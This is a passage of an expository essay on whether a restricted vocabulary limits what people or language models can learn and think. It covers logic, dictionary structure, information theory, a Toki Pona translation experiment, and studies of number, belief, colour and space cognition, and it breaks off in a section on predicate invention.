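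Even when the theory and the definitions obey the same restriction, the guarantee can fail. In *Finite-variable logics do not have weak Beth definability property*, Andréka and Németi (2014) limited the number of variables, the letters such as x and y that work roughly like "this one" and "the other one". Using three variables, they described a world of seven objects in groups of three, two and two, and wrote a condition that exactly one member of the group of three satisfies. But a three-variable formula of any length that is true of one member of that group is true of all three, so a definition needs at least a fourth variable. They proved that the same failure occurs with any fixed number of variables from three up. In *Living without Beth and Craig*, Jung and Wolter (2020) studied a logic with only two variables, in which definitions can also be missing. They found that a computer can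 always determine whether a particular definition exists, although this is harder than checking whether a statement is valid.

These results fit Kuhn's ratings of controlled languages, in which restrictions on grammar reduced expressiveness more than restrictions on vocabulary did. They do not prove that every word deleted from English has a paraphrase, because English is not a first-order theory and the meanings of its words have no exact boundaries. Finding out how few words people can manage with requires studies of real vocabularies.

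### How small a vocabulary can be

A dictionary defines every word with other words, so it must contain loops. If it defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", a reader who knows neither word learns nothing from either definition. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) asked how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others from their definitions. They drew each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps to define. The reader must already know at least one word in every loop, so the answer is the size of the smallest set of words that meets this condition.

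| Dictionary | Words analysed | Smallest defining set found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

The smallest set is so hard to compute that the figures for the two largest dictionaries are only close to the minimum. Each dictionary also has a huge number of smallest sets, so if a censor deletes a word from one, another set without that word may serve the same purpose.

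The sets are smaller than a working vocabulary would be because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and assumed the reader already knows words such as "if" and "not". They also ignored word order and used only the first meaning of each word, so a definition that contains "right" in the sense of "correct" would count as understood by a reader who knows only the direction. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding*, tried to separate such senses by converting definitions into diagrams of their meaning, but still kept only the first sense when several ended up under one label.

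Dictionary definitions are also looser than a logician's. A dictionary might define an eel as a long, thin fish, which gives a reader the idea but also fits a pipefish. A reader who knew the 373 words could reach some definition of every other word in the Cambridge dictionary, but those definitions would not always preserve the distinctions between the original words. The two smaller dictionaries show how hard it is to keep to a word list. Their publishers had promised to define everything with 2,000 common words, but Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found definitions in both that used other words.

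Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues nevertheless argue that, given enough time and words, any language can express anything another can, except new sensations, which a person has to experience. Their example is *Schadenfreude*, which English had no word for but could express as "glee at another's misfortune". People cannot learn their first words from definitions, and the study assumes that they learn them through their senses.

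In her theory of Natural Semantic Metalanguage, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka proposes, more boldly, that a few basic meanings, or primes, such as *someone*, *want*, *good* and *because*, have a word or phrase in every language and can explain all other meanings. According to *Vec2Gloss* (2023), primes are supposed to be indefinable, indispensable, universal and able to combine with each other. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) counts 64 primes, and recent lists have about 65. Wierzbicka began with fourteen in 1972, so even the theory's supporters came to think that the early list was too short.

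Critics doubt that paraphrases in primes match the words they replace. For example, one might paraphrase "magnet" using little more than primes: "A thing of one kind. When things of some other kinds are near this thing, they move because of it. After this, they are very near it." This also describes a balloon rubbed on a sleeve, which attracts scraps of paper. To exclude the balloon, the writer has to identify iron, which is not a prime and would need its own long paraphrase. Supporters of the theory allow for this by letting explanations include some intermediate words, such as "water" and "hands", which they explain separately, so in practice they write with more than 65 words.

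Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic *xkcd*, tested a larger list in *Thing Explainer* (2015), which describes complicated machines using only the thousand most common English words. A nuclear power station became a "heavy metal power building" and the International Space Station a "shared space house". He called his list the "ten hundred" words because "thousand" was not on it. "Ten hundred" means the same as "thousand", but "heavy metal" is less specific than "uranium" because it also includes lead, which cannot power a reactor. Munroe's detailed drawings and the surrounding text supply some of what the phrases leave out, so the book is not a test of the thousand words alone. It does suggest that ordinary readers can learn how a reactor works without its technical vocabulary.

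### The cost in length

Information theory gives a rough measure of how much longer a text has to be when its vocabulary shrinks. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one word out of N equally likely words conveys log₂ N bits, which is also the most that any single word from a list of that length can convey on average. For a large English vocabulary of 50,000 words, Basic English and Toki Pona, the figures are:

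log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6  log₂ 850 ≈ 9.7  log₂ 130 ≈ 7.0

Dividing the first figure by each of the others gives the minimum number of words needed, on average over a long text, to replace one word from the large vocabulary. This is 15.6 / 9.7 ≈ 1.6 words of Basic English, or 15.6 / 7.0 ≈ 2.2 words of Toki Pona. For a single word chosen in isolation, two words of Toki Pona are too few, because they make only 130 × 130 = 16,900 pairs. Three words make about 2.2 million combinations, which is far more than enough.

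The calculation treats all 50,000 words as equally likely and each choice as independent of the words around it. In real English, "the" makes up about one word in twenty, so it conveys only about 4.3 bits, and context makes many other words easy to guess. The Toki Pona version therefore has less information to carry, and the true minimum could be below 2.2. The calculation also assumes that every string of Toki Pona words is grammatical and has its own meaning. Neither is true, which raises the minimum. Finally, it assumes that the translation preserves every distinction in the original.

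Translators often give up the last of these. If a translator used exactly two Toki Pona words for each of the 50,000 English words, about three English words on average would share each pair. The reader would then need roughly 1.6 more bits from the context to recover each original word. A small vocabulary therefore makes a text longer or vaguer, and usually some of both.

### A hovercraft in Toki Pona

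To see how a language model learns to write with such a vocabulary, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, on pairs of sentences in English and Toki Pona, saving copies during training. They asked it to translate sentences including "My hovercraft is full of eels". At the start, the model wrote an ungrammatical sentence and left "eels" in English. After about 65,000 tokens, it still used the English word "eel" and called the hovercraft just a house. After about 262,000, it wrote *tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja*, or "My water-moving house has a rope fish".

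The model had learned circumlocution, and the sentence no longer contained any English, but it had also lost some of the meaning. It leaves out that the hovercraft is full, and *tomo tawa telo* is what Toki Pona speakers commonly call any boat. The model may have learned this as a ready-made phrase instead of working out a description of a hovercraft. The reference translation is also vague and uses the same phrase. It has nine words to the English six, a ratio of 1.5, compared with the 2.2 calculated above. The ratio is lower partly because "my", "is" and "of" convey little information, and partly because the translation no longer distinguishes a hovercraft from a ferry.

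Lost distinctions like these should cause more trouble for readers than for writers. A reader who sees *tomo tawa telo* has to choose between "boat", "ship", "ferry" and "hovercraft", but the phrase doesn't determine which. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, two large models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5, together averaged 52.1 points when writing Toki Pona and 34.5 when reading it. The gap remained after training, with the fine-tuned Qwen model scoring 59.6 for writing and 41.1 for reading. For most of the other constructed languages, models did better at reading.

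The size of the gap is hard to interpret, however, because the scores measure how many words and strings of letters a translation shares with a reference translation. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so even a poor translation into it will share many words with the reference by chance. A correct English translation can still score badly, for example by using "ship" where the reference has "boat". Comparing scores for translation into English from different languages avoids part of this problem. After training, Qwen scored 41.1 from Toki Pona, the lowest of the eight languages in the experiment, compared with 46.3 from Lojban, 55.4 from Klingon and 74.2 from Quenya, a language invented by J. R. R. Tolkien. The sentences differed between languages, which may explain some of the difference in scores, but the result is what one would expect if readers have to guess more with Toki Pona.

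The experiment is about expression, because Qwen had already learned English, including the word "hovercraft", before it saw these sentence pairs. Jeong and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations for 100 words in each of the eight languages with its activations for their English meanings. The two became more alike during training, which suggests the model was attaching the new words to representations it already had. A model that had read only Toki Pona would have no such representations, and would have to learn about hovercraft from whatever descriptions the Toki Pona texts contained.

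### How much information a corpus can pass on

A result called the data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on what such a model could learn. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X, on average. If a model gets all its information about the world from its training corpus, then:

I(world; model) ≤ I(world; corpus)

No training method or increase in model size can get around this limit. But once fine-tuning or a prompt adds information, the inequality applies to all the model's sources together.

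Ann, Bea and Cat can be ordered by height in six ways. If all six are equally likely, learning the full order gives log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Suppose the corpus records only that Ann is the tallest. This gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and the missing bit is whether Bea is taller than Cat. As in Padoa's pair of situations, the two remaining orders produce the same corpus. A model trained on it can therefore only guess which order is real, and over many such cases it will be right half the time.

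Now suppose the corpus includes every comparison, such as "Ann is taller than Bea", but never the word "tallest". It still contains the full 2.6 bits. The model can work out who is tallest without exceeding the limit, because the answer adds no information to the comparisons. Removing the word does not lower the limit, so a censor who wants to lower it has to remove comparisons.

The same reasoning applies when developers rewrite a corpus in a restricted language. If they replace "magnet" everywhere with an unused word such as "blick", anyone with the list of replacements could reverse the change, so the new corpus contains as much information as the old one. A precise paraphrase also preserves the information, though it is longer. But if they replace both "magnet" and "pebble" with "hard thing", and nothing else in the passage shows which object is meant, the corpus loses information about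 the world, and the restriction on words has also become a restriction on content.

The inequality limits what a learner can know about the world, but a learner can form a concept without knowing any facts about what it applies to. The model that has read only that Ann is the tallest could still have the concept of the second-tallest person, without knowing who that is. Mathematicians define shapes that nobody has ever seen. The inequality also does not guarantee that a learner will form every concept its information supports, because it does not account for how much work this requires. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, but a beginner who has memorised the rules still cannot find those moves.

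## Whether people can think what their language has no word for

A beginner who has memorised the rules of chess still lacks concepts that strong players use, and a strong player can teach some of them by naming them. Words might therefore affect which concepts a learner forms, even when the learner already has the information needed to form them. If so, people whose language lacks a word should struggle with thoughts that others find easy. Psychologists have looked for such difficulties in thinking about numbers, other people's beliefs, colours and directions, and the best evidence for a real limit comes from numbers.

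### Whorf's claim

The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf made linguistic relativity famous with essays mostly from the 1930s. He claimed that Hopi, a language of Arizona, has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to time, and concluded that its speakers had no general notion of time as something that flows evenly from past to future. This is close to the strong form of the thesis, in which language limits what people can think. Elsewhere Whorf wrote more cautiously that different grammars direct their speakers towards different kinds of observation. This is the weak form, in which language affects what people notice, remember or find easy.

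Whorf was wrong that Hopi has no expressions for time. In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki filled a book of more than 600 pages with them. But even if Whorf had been right about the vocabulary, it would not have supported his conclusion about how Hopi speakers thought, because he had no measure of their thinking apart from their speech. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) has the same limitation. It compares the relations among 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and reports more agreement on social and cultural meanings than on nature and motion. But its measurements come from the internal activity of two multilingual models, and it tested no people, so the differences it reports are between languages and may not exist in their speakers' thinking.

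In *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, Gordon (2004) divided the strong thesis into two questions: whether one language has terms that another cannot translate and, if so, whether the lack of a translation prevents speakers of the second language from having the concept. He set aside words such as "molecule", since a community without chemistry lacks the science as well as the word. Number is a better test because everyone can see the objects, whatever they call the quantity.

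### Number without number words

Gordon worked with the Pirahã, a group of fewer than 200 hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon who speak almost only their own language. He reported that they had three words for quantity, meaning roughly one, roughly two, and many. In most of his tasks, he laid out familiar objects and asked a participant to put down the same number of batteries. Seven adults took part, and four men supplied most of the data.

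They were fairly accurate with two or three objects and less accurate with more. In the easiest task, copying a line of batteries, they were right about three-quarters of the time even with the largest sets. In some of the harder tasks, such as matching a cluster of nuts, accuracy on large sets fell as low as zero. The average answer was still close to the right number, and the spread of the answers grew in proportion to it:

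standard deviation / number of objects ≈ 0.15

College students have about the same ratio when they estimate without counting. If the errors follow a bell curve, someone who estimates eight objects this way will be exactly right about a third of the time. Gordon concluded that the Pirahã could not represent exact quantities of even four or five, and called this "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

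A study published at the same time found similar results in another Amazonian people. Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group*, tested speakers of Mundurukú, which has no words for numbers beyond five. The speakers could compare and add large quantities approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five.

In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) went back to the Pirahã and first checked their number words. When the researchers put out spools of thread one at a time, every speaker called a single spool *hói*. When they started with ten spools and took some away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something like "few", so Pirahã may have no word even for "one". The researchers then gave 14 adults a series of tasks matching spools with balloons,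 although only nine did the last task.

| Task | What the participant had to match | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | an even row of spools in view | 54 of 56 |
| Uneven | a row of irregular groups in view | 50 of 56 |
| Orthogonal | a row in view, running away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden | a row that the experimenter then covered | 24 of 56 |
| Nuts in a can | spools dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

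Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's participants had made mistakes in the simplest task because his batteries rolled on an uneven surface. Their own participants evidently understood that one balloon too many was a wrong answer, but in the harder tasks they had no way to carry an exact number from one place or moment to another. Frank and colleagues therefore called number words a "cognitive technology", a tool that helps people keep track of quantities but does not create the idea of an exact quantity.

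Near-perfect matching in the easy tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a participant can put a balloon in front of each spool until no spool is left over without knowing how many there are. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* records that Stanislas Dehaene, one of the researchers on the Mundurukú study, did not believe the result, and that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora failed to replicate the result when they repeated the one-to-one task in 2012, as Pirahã speakers again made mistakes with more than three objects. Everett and Madora suggested that earlier number lessons in the village Frank's team visited might explain the team's better results. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that language plays a fundamental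 role in recognising exact quantities above three.

Results from the harder tasks are also difficult to interpret. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson prevented English speakers from counting and found that they matched quantities much as the Pirahã did. The English speakers had the concept of exactly eight, so a person who fails to match eight hidden spools may have it too, and lack only a way of keeping track of the number.

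### Number in a culture that counts

The Pirahã differ from English speakers in much more than vocabulary. They use no money and no units of measurement, so they have had little practice with exact quantities. To separate language from culture, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language (*Number without a language model*, 2011). Such people are called homesigners because they communicate with gestures they developed at home. All four earned money, recognised banknotes and could judge which of two was worth more.

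The homesigners used their fingers to communicate numbers, but not always accurately. One of them held up nine fingers when retelling a story about ten sheep. When they showed how many objects were on a card, they were right every time for up to three objects but only 44% of the time for larger sets, even with no time limit. On six matching tasks, they got 33% of the larger sets right. Four hearing Nicaraguans without schooling got 91%, and two deaf users of American Sign Language got 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the result.

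Another task tested whether the homesigners understood that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put objects in a box and held up that number of fingers. She then left the objects alone, stirred them, took one out, put it back, or doubled the number. When the number was the same, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When the number had changed, they never repeated the gesture, and on 92.5% of trials they adjusted it in the right direction. They therefore understood exact size without number words, but had no reliable way to find out what the size was.

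They sometimes raised a finger for each object they could see, which is part of a method for keeping count. But none of them did this when the experimenter knocked several times on their fist and they had to knock the same number of times, though a running tally would have helped most there. She tapped two of them on the toes instead, to leave their hands free, and they still did not use their fingers.

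### A missing word or a missing procedure

To count, a person needs more than words. They must go through a list of symbols in a fixed order, assign one to each object, and take the last as the size of the set. The evidence suggests that people who cannot represent large exact numbers lack this procedure, and that words are the most common way to carry it out.

In *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 adults from a single people, the Tsimane' of Bolivia, to avoid comparing different cultures. Half could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and half to at least 40. Participants matched lines of pebbles, which the researchers lengthened after right answers and shortened after wrong ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*,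 the high counters made no mistakes when the two lines were parallel, while the low counters were right on 70% of trials with more than five pebbles. When the lines were at right angles, the low counters lost track between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high counters became less accurate after 28. Participants switched from exact matching to estimation at or below the highest number they could count to.

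Pitt and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence that language enables people to have concepts of large exact numbers. However, the study was observational, and adults who can count to 40 may also have had more schooling or more practice with quantities. The limit also did not come from the language's vocabulary. Tsimane' has number words up to 100, according to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, but the low counters had not learned to count to thirty.

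Gibson told MIT News that the symbols need not be words, and that people could use their fingers. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of an abacus, whose counters represent very large numbers without words. Practised users can calculate on an imagined abacus.

Number words do not seem to be enough without a counting procedure. Mundurukú has expressions for numbers up to five, but its speakers use only *one* and *two* exactly. *The counting principle makes number words unique* attributes this to the lack of a counting routine. *Does Grammatical Structure Accelerate Number Word Learning?* describes a similar stage in young children in the United States, who memorise and recite "one, two, three, four, five" at around age two, before they know what most of the words mean.

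People can make number words out of other words if they have a procedure for counting. da Silva Sinha, Kamaiura Sabino and colleagues (2026) studied Awetý, whose speakers count on their fingers and toes and describe what they are doing, in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*. Their expression for three means roughly "a pair without a side", seven is a pair that has crossed over to the other hand, and twenty is "our feet are complete". An earlier account had credited the language with only five or ten number words. Twelve Awetý speakers matched quantities up to twenty with average accuracies between 87.5% and 96.7%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them and twelve speakers of Brazilian Portuguese. All the Awetý speakers said they could not count past twenty in their language. The researchers did not test larger quantities, so they could not tell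 whether exact matching stops there too.

In some cases people have done exact number tasks without number words or counting. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* recounts a study of Australian children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, languages without words for large exact numbers. They did as well on these tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne, and they relied on the spatial arrangement of the objects, which the Melbourne children rarely did. Languages that lack number words can also gain them. Most Pano languages of the Amazon have established words only for one and two, but *Making up numbers in Pano languages* reports that speakers have recently borrowed Spanish numerals and invented expressions of their own, partly under economic pressure.

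Deleting the number words from a language would not stop people from thinking about exact quantities if they could still count with fingers, knots or pebbles. To prevent such thoughts, a censor would have to remove the information about how to count.

### Other people's beliefs

Psychologists often use a false-belief task to test whether someone understands that other people can be mistaken. In the version that Scientific American describes, a series of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then completes the story by choosing between a picture of the first boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the toy's new place.

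In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave a false-belief task to users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children began to create at a school in Managua in the late 1970s. Adults who had learned an early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", and failed the task. Over the following two years, those whose language developed also improved on the task, although they already had decades of social experience.

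Following the same people over time makes this better evidence than a comparison between groups. But signers who pick up a sign for "think" also take part in more conversations about what people think, where they learn about misunderstandings they would not have noticed by watching. The study cannot separate the effect of the new signs from the effect of this information.

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports a later study that kept the role of language in the task to a minimum. Participants chose the best of three plates of cookies and discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. They then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose, and earned a little money if they were right. A second task used a matchbox containing a key. None of the four homesigners passed either task. They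 predicted that the newcomer would act on what they themselves knew. Of six people who had learned the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, three passed the cookie task and one passed the matchbox task.

The homesigners' difficulty was specific to beliefs, since they had no trouble indicating what a person sitting opposite them could see. However, only four of the eight hearing Spanish speakers without schooling passed the cookie task, and only three the matchbox task, although Spanish has words for "believe" and "know". Having the words is evidently not enough, and Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling and contact with a wider range of people also matter.

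Studies of deaf children have tried to find out which part of language helps children understand false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which children who learned language late also came to understand false beliefs late, even on tasks that required few words. Vocabulary predicted their success, and so did understanding sentences such as "He thinks that the toy is under the bed", whose grammar lets a speaker put a false statement inside a true one. However, *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* criticises one study for apparently relying on written tests, which may partly have measured the deaf participants' reading and writing skills.

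### Colour

Russian has no single everyday word for blue; speakers call light blue *goluboy* and dark blue *siniy*. Winawer and colleagues (2007) showed about fifty speakers of Russian and English three blue squares and asked which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers answered faster when they would call one of the lower squares *goluboy* and the other *siniy*. English speakers showed no such advantage.

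The Russian speakers might have learned over many years to see the two blues as more different, or they might have been silently naming the squares during the task. Winawer and colleagues tested this with verbal interference, a second task that occupies participants' use of words. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us* explains that a verbal task should reduce the advantage if language is involved at that moment, but a nonverbal task should not. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they had to remember a string of digits but remained when they had to remember a spatial pattern. This suggests that they were using the colour words as they compared the squares, and that their perception had not permanently changed.

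Other experiments have tested memory. Someone sees a colour and shortly afterwards picks it out from two similar ones. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other blue, while speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better across boundaries between their own colour terms. The paper explains this as a reasonable way to deal with an uncertain memory. In simplified form:

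remembered colour = w × colour seen + (1 − w) × typical colour of its category

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it falls as the memory becomes less certain. When the colour is still in view, w is close to 1 and the category has almost no effect.

These effects are small and do not always replicate. In 2015 Wright, Davies and Franklin ran a large study of colour memory in adults and children from two language groups, and their analyses consistently favoured the hypothesis that language had no effect. In 2020 Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes tested Russian speakers again with more carefully controlled blues and concluded that language had only a limited influence on colour discrimination. Even the positive results do not support the strong thesis. *Language and Color Perception* reviews studies of colour terms that Korean has and English lacks, in which speakers of the two languages could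 discriminate equally small differences in colour.

### Space

Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, do not use words for left and right to describe where objects are. They might say that a cup is "uphill" of a pot even when both are on a level table, because the land around them slopes in a known direction. In the 1990s a group led by the linguist Stephen Levinson tested whether they also remember layouts this way. Each participant memorised a row of toy animals on a table, turned around to face a second table, and set up the row "the same" as before. After the turn, animals that had faced both left and uphill could face only one of those directions. Dutch speakers mostly made the animals face left again, and Tzeltal speakers mostly made them face uphill.

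Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman (2002) argued that surroundings could explain the difference as well as language could. They gave American students a similar task and changed the visible landmarks, such as the view from the window or a toy on the table. The students all spoke English, but their answers changed with the landmarks. Levinson and colleagues replied that year that Li and Gleitman had confused two ways of remembering a direction. They argued that a student who lines up animals with a nearby toy is using the toy as a reference point and need not have a sense of a fixed direction such as uphill or north. They ran further experiments to separate the two, and argued that the American results were compatible with their theory.

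The instruction to make the row "the same" has two correct answers, so the task measures which one people prefer. In 2011 Li, Gleitman and others gave Tzeltal speakers problems that had only one correct answer. They easily solved problems that required tracking left and right relative to their own bodies, and generally did better on these than on problems that required tracking a fixed direction. Tzeltal speakers can therefore use a distinction that their language does not express in this way. Their language may still affect how they interpret an ambiguous request.

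Evidence from Nicaragua also suggests that learning spatial language helps people solve spatial problems. Memory Key's *Language helps people solve spatial problems* reports that signers in their twenties, who had learned a more developed form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, did better than signers in their thirties on two tasks that involved finding a hidden object. But National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* notes that other parts of the language had also become more complex, including its signs for mental states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spatial signs.

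### Thought without language

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, *Nature*, 2024) reviews the evidence on whether people need language to think. Some of that evidence comes from people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to understand or produce language after brain damage. Some of these people can still do arithmetic, reason about causes, find their way around, and work out what another person believes. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could not use word order to tell who did what to whom in a sentence, but could still distinguish 5 − 10 from 10 − 5 and solve arithmetic problems with brackets.

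Brain imaging in healthy people supports the same conclusion. The areas that respond strongly to written or spoken sentences respond little when the same person does arithmetic or solves logic problems. Some people also speak fluently despite serious difficulties with reasoning. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for the forms of thought that researchers have tested.

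This is strong evidence against the idea that people think in the words of their language, but weaker evidence about where their concepts came from. People with aphasia had usually spoken for decades before their injury, and Varley's patients had learned the digits and the rules of arithmetic at school. Someone who learned about false beliefs from conversation might still understand them after losing the ability to converse. Gibson and Piantadosi also worked on the Tsimane' study, and the two positions are compatible, because language could teach a person to count without being the medium in which that person later thinks about numbers.

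*Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* cites experiments in which infants, monkeys, fish and horses kept track of small quantities without language. But the study also found that deaf children who got access to a first language late had more trouble even with small quantities. This suggests that early language may help children use an ability that does not itself depend on words.

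### How anyone learns a new concept

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept that they could not already express in thought. He assumed that learning a concept means guessing what a word applies to and checking the guess against examples. Suppose a child hears people call certain stones "blicks" and arrives at this hypothesis:

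for every x, "blick" applies to x ↔ x is a stone that pulls iron

To form this hypothesis, the child must already be able to think of stones, pulling and iron. Learning the word gives the child a convenient label for a combination of ideas the child could already have thought of. If a concept is not a combination of others, the child cannot state the correct hypothesis without already having the concept. Fodor therefore concluded that all such basic concepts must be innate, although experience may be needed to activate them.

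The argument resembles the proof that "tallest" cannot define "taller than", since a learner with only the first concept could never state a hypothesis about the second. If Fodor was right, a restricted language could neither give its speakers a basic concept nor prevent them from having one. His view requires a very long list of innate concepts. He thought most words cannot be broken down into definitions, so he was prepared to treat even a concept such as *carburettor* as innate, which most of his critics found absurd.

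The psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's assumption about learning, and number is her main example. She starts from two abilities that people share with other animals, which Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) summarise. One keeps exact track of up to three individual objects, and the other represents larger quantities approximately. Neither can represent exactly seven. In Carey's account, children get from these to exact numbers in several steps:

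1. They memorise the list of number words in order, without knowing what most of the words mean.
2. They learn that "one" applies to single objects, and then learn "two" and "three" separately, using the ability to track individual objects.
3. They notice that moving to the next word in the list goes with adding one object to the set.
4. They extend this to the rest of the list, so that each word stands for exactly one more than the word before it.

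In the last step, the child learns that if a word in the list stands for n, the next one stands for n + 1, which psychologists call the successor principle. In this account, the words are placeholders for concepts the child does not yet have, and their order provides a structure that neither of the starting abilities had.

How children learn numbers fits Carey's steps. MIT News reports that Tsimane' children, like children in industrialised countries, learn "one", "two", "three" and "four" in turn and then suddenly understand all the number words they know. They go through these stages between about five and eight years of age, while children in industrialised societies start at about two and finish by four or five. The difference suggests that the timing depends on practice as well as age. But a supporter of innate number concepts could reply that Tsimane' children just learn the names for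 those concepts later. *Core Knowledge Language and Number* (Spelke, 2017) describes three accounts of how people come to have natural number concepts, one of which is that the concepts are innate.

Critics of Carey's account have concentrated on its last steps. To notice that the next word means "one more", a child must already be able to think "one more", and Fodor's supporters ask where that thought came from. In 2006 Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield added that the child's evidence also fits a system in which the numbers eventually return to the start, like the hours on a clock, so something must lead the child to prefer a list that never repeats. Carey's account may therefore describe how children combine abilities they already have, some of them more powerful than the two she starts with. It still gives the list a role that is missing from Fodor's argument, because a child can learn the symbols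 and the rules for using them before understanding them. Carey's steps don't require the symbols to be words.

### What carries over to a model trained on text

A Pirahã speaker who has no word for seven can still see seven spools, pick them up and put a balloon beside each one. People get information from perceiving and acting, so they can lack a word and still have most of what they need to form the concept. A model trained only on text can learn about the spools only from what someone wrote about them.

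If writers called every large quantity "many", a model trained only on their texts could not tell seven spools from eight, though a person could by looking at them. The model would lose little if the writers instead described seven spools as one for each finger of one hand and two more. The human experiments cannot show how much information a corpus would preserve through such descriptions, because the participants could always see, hear or feel the objects.

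Ordinary text carries a lot of information about perception. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that models can predict how people judge sensations such as colours. But those models had read plenty of text in which people named and compared colours, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from a corpus without colour words. A model that also learns from images, or from controlling a robot, recovers some of the missing information without having words for it.

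Models also differ from people in memory, which may make words less important for them. The Pirahã had the most trouble when they had to remember a quantity or carry it from one place to another, and number words help people do this. A language model can refer back to any part of a prompt that fits in its context window, so it may need words less as reminders. The homesigners' difficulties with false beliefs are probably more relevant to models, because they had missed a lifetime of conversation about what other people think. The equivalent for a model would be a corpus with no discussion of people's beliefs, which is a restriction on content.

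## How learning systems form concepts their training language does not name

Whether a learning system needs a word for a concept depends on how it stores what it has learned. Some programs store it as formulas in a language their designers chose, and cannot learn a rule that the language cannot express. A neural network stores it as numbers, and since 2022 researchers have found networks that represent the state of a game board, positions on a circle and ideas about chess, although nothing in the training data named them.

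### Learners confined to a given language

A symbolic learning program searches for a rule that fits its examples, and writes the rule in a fixed formal language. Researchers call the restrictions of this language the program's language bias. Restricting the language necessarily limits what such a program can represent, because it searches only among rules that the language can express.

Suppose a program has to predict which stones attract iron. Its language has only the terms *grey*, *heavy* and *round*, which the program can join with "and".

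| Stone | Grey | Heavy | Round | Pulls iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | yes | no | no |

The rule "grey and heavy" fits the first three stones but not stone D. No other rule in the language fits all four, because A and D have identical descriptions. Every rule gives both stones the same answer and so gets one of them wrong, and more examples or a faster computer would not change that.

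The missing term also removes information here, because the program receives only the three terms for each stone. But a restricted grammar can prevent the program from finding the rule even when it has all the information. Suppose the stones that pull iron are grey or round. The program receives whether each stone is grey and whether it is round, but it can only use "and", so it cannot write the rule. Fodor's argument treats people in much the same way, as learners who can test only the hypotheses they can already state in thought.

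### Programs that add their own terms

Since the late 1980s, researchers have built symbolic programs that can extend their own language. They call this predicate invention, a predicate being a term for a property or relation. Suppose a program has examples of people and their grandparents, and its language contains only *mother* and *father*. It could write four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. Or it could invent a term, p:

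p(x, y) ← mother(x, y)
p(x, y) ← father(x, y)
grandparent(x, z) ← p(x, y) ∧ p(y, z)

The arrow means "if", and mother(x, y) means that x is the mother of y. People would call p "parent", but any label would work in the program. The term is eliminable in the logician's sense, so it adds no new claims about grandparents, but it can make programs much shorter. Defining great-great-grandparents, who are four generations back, takes sixteen rules without p but still only three with it.

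An invented term can do more than abbreviate if the grammar allows a rule to refer to itself:

q(x, y) ← p(x, y)
q(x, z) ← p(x, y) ∧ q(y, z)

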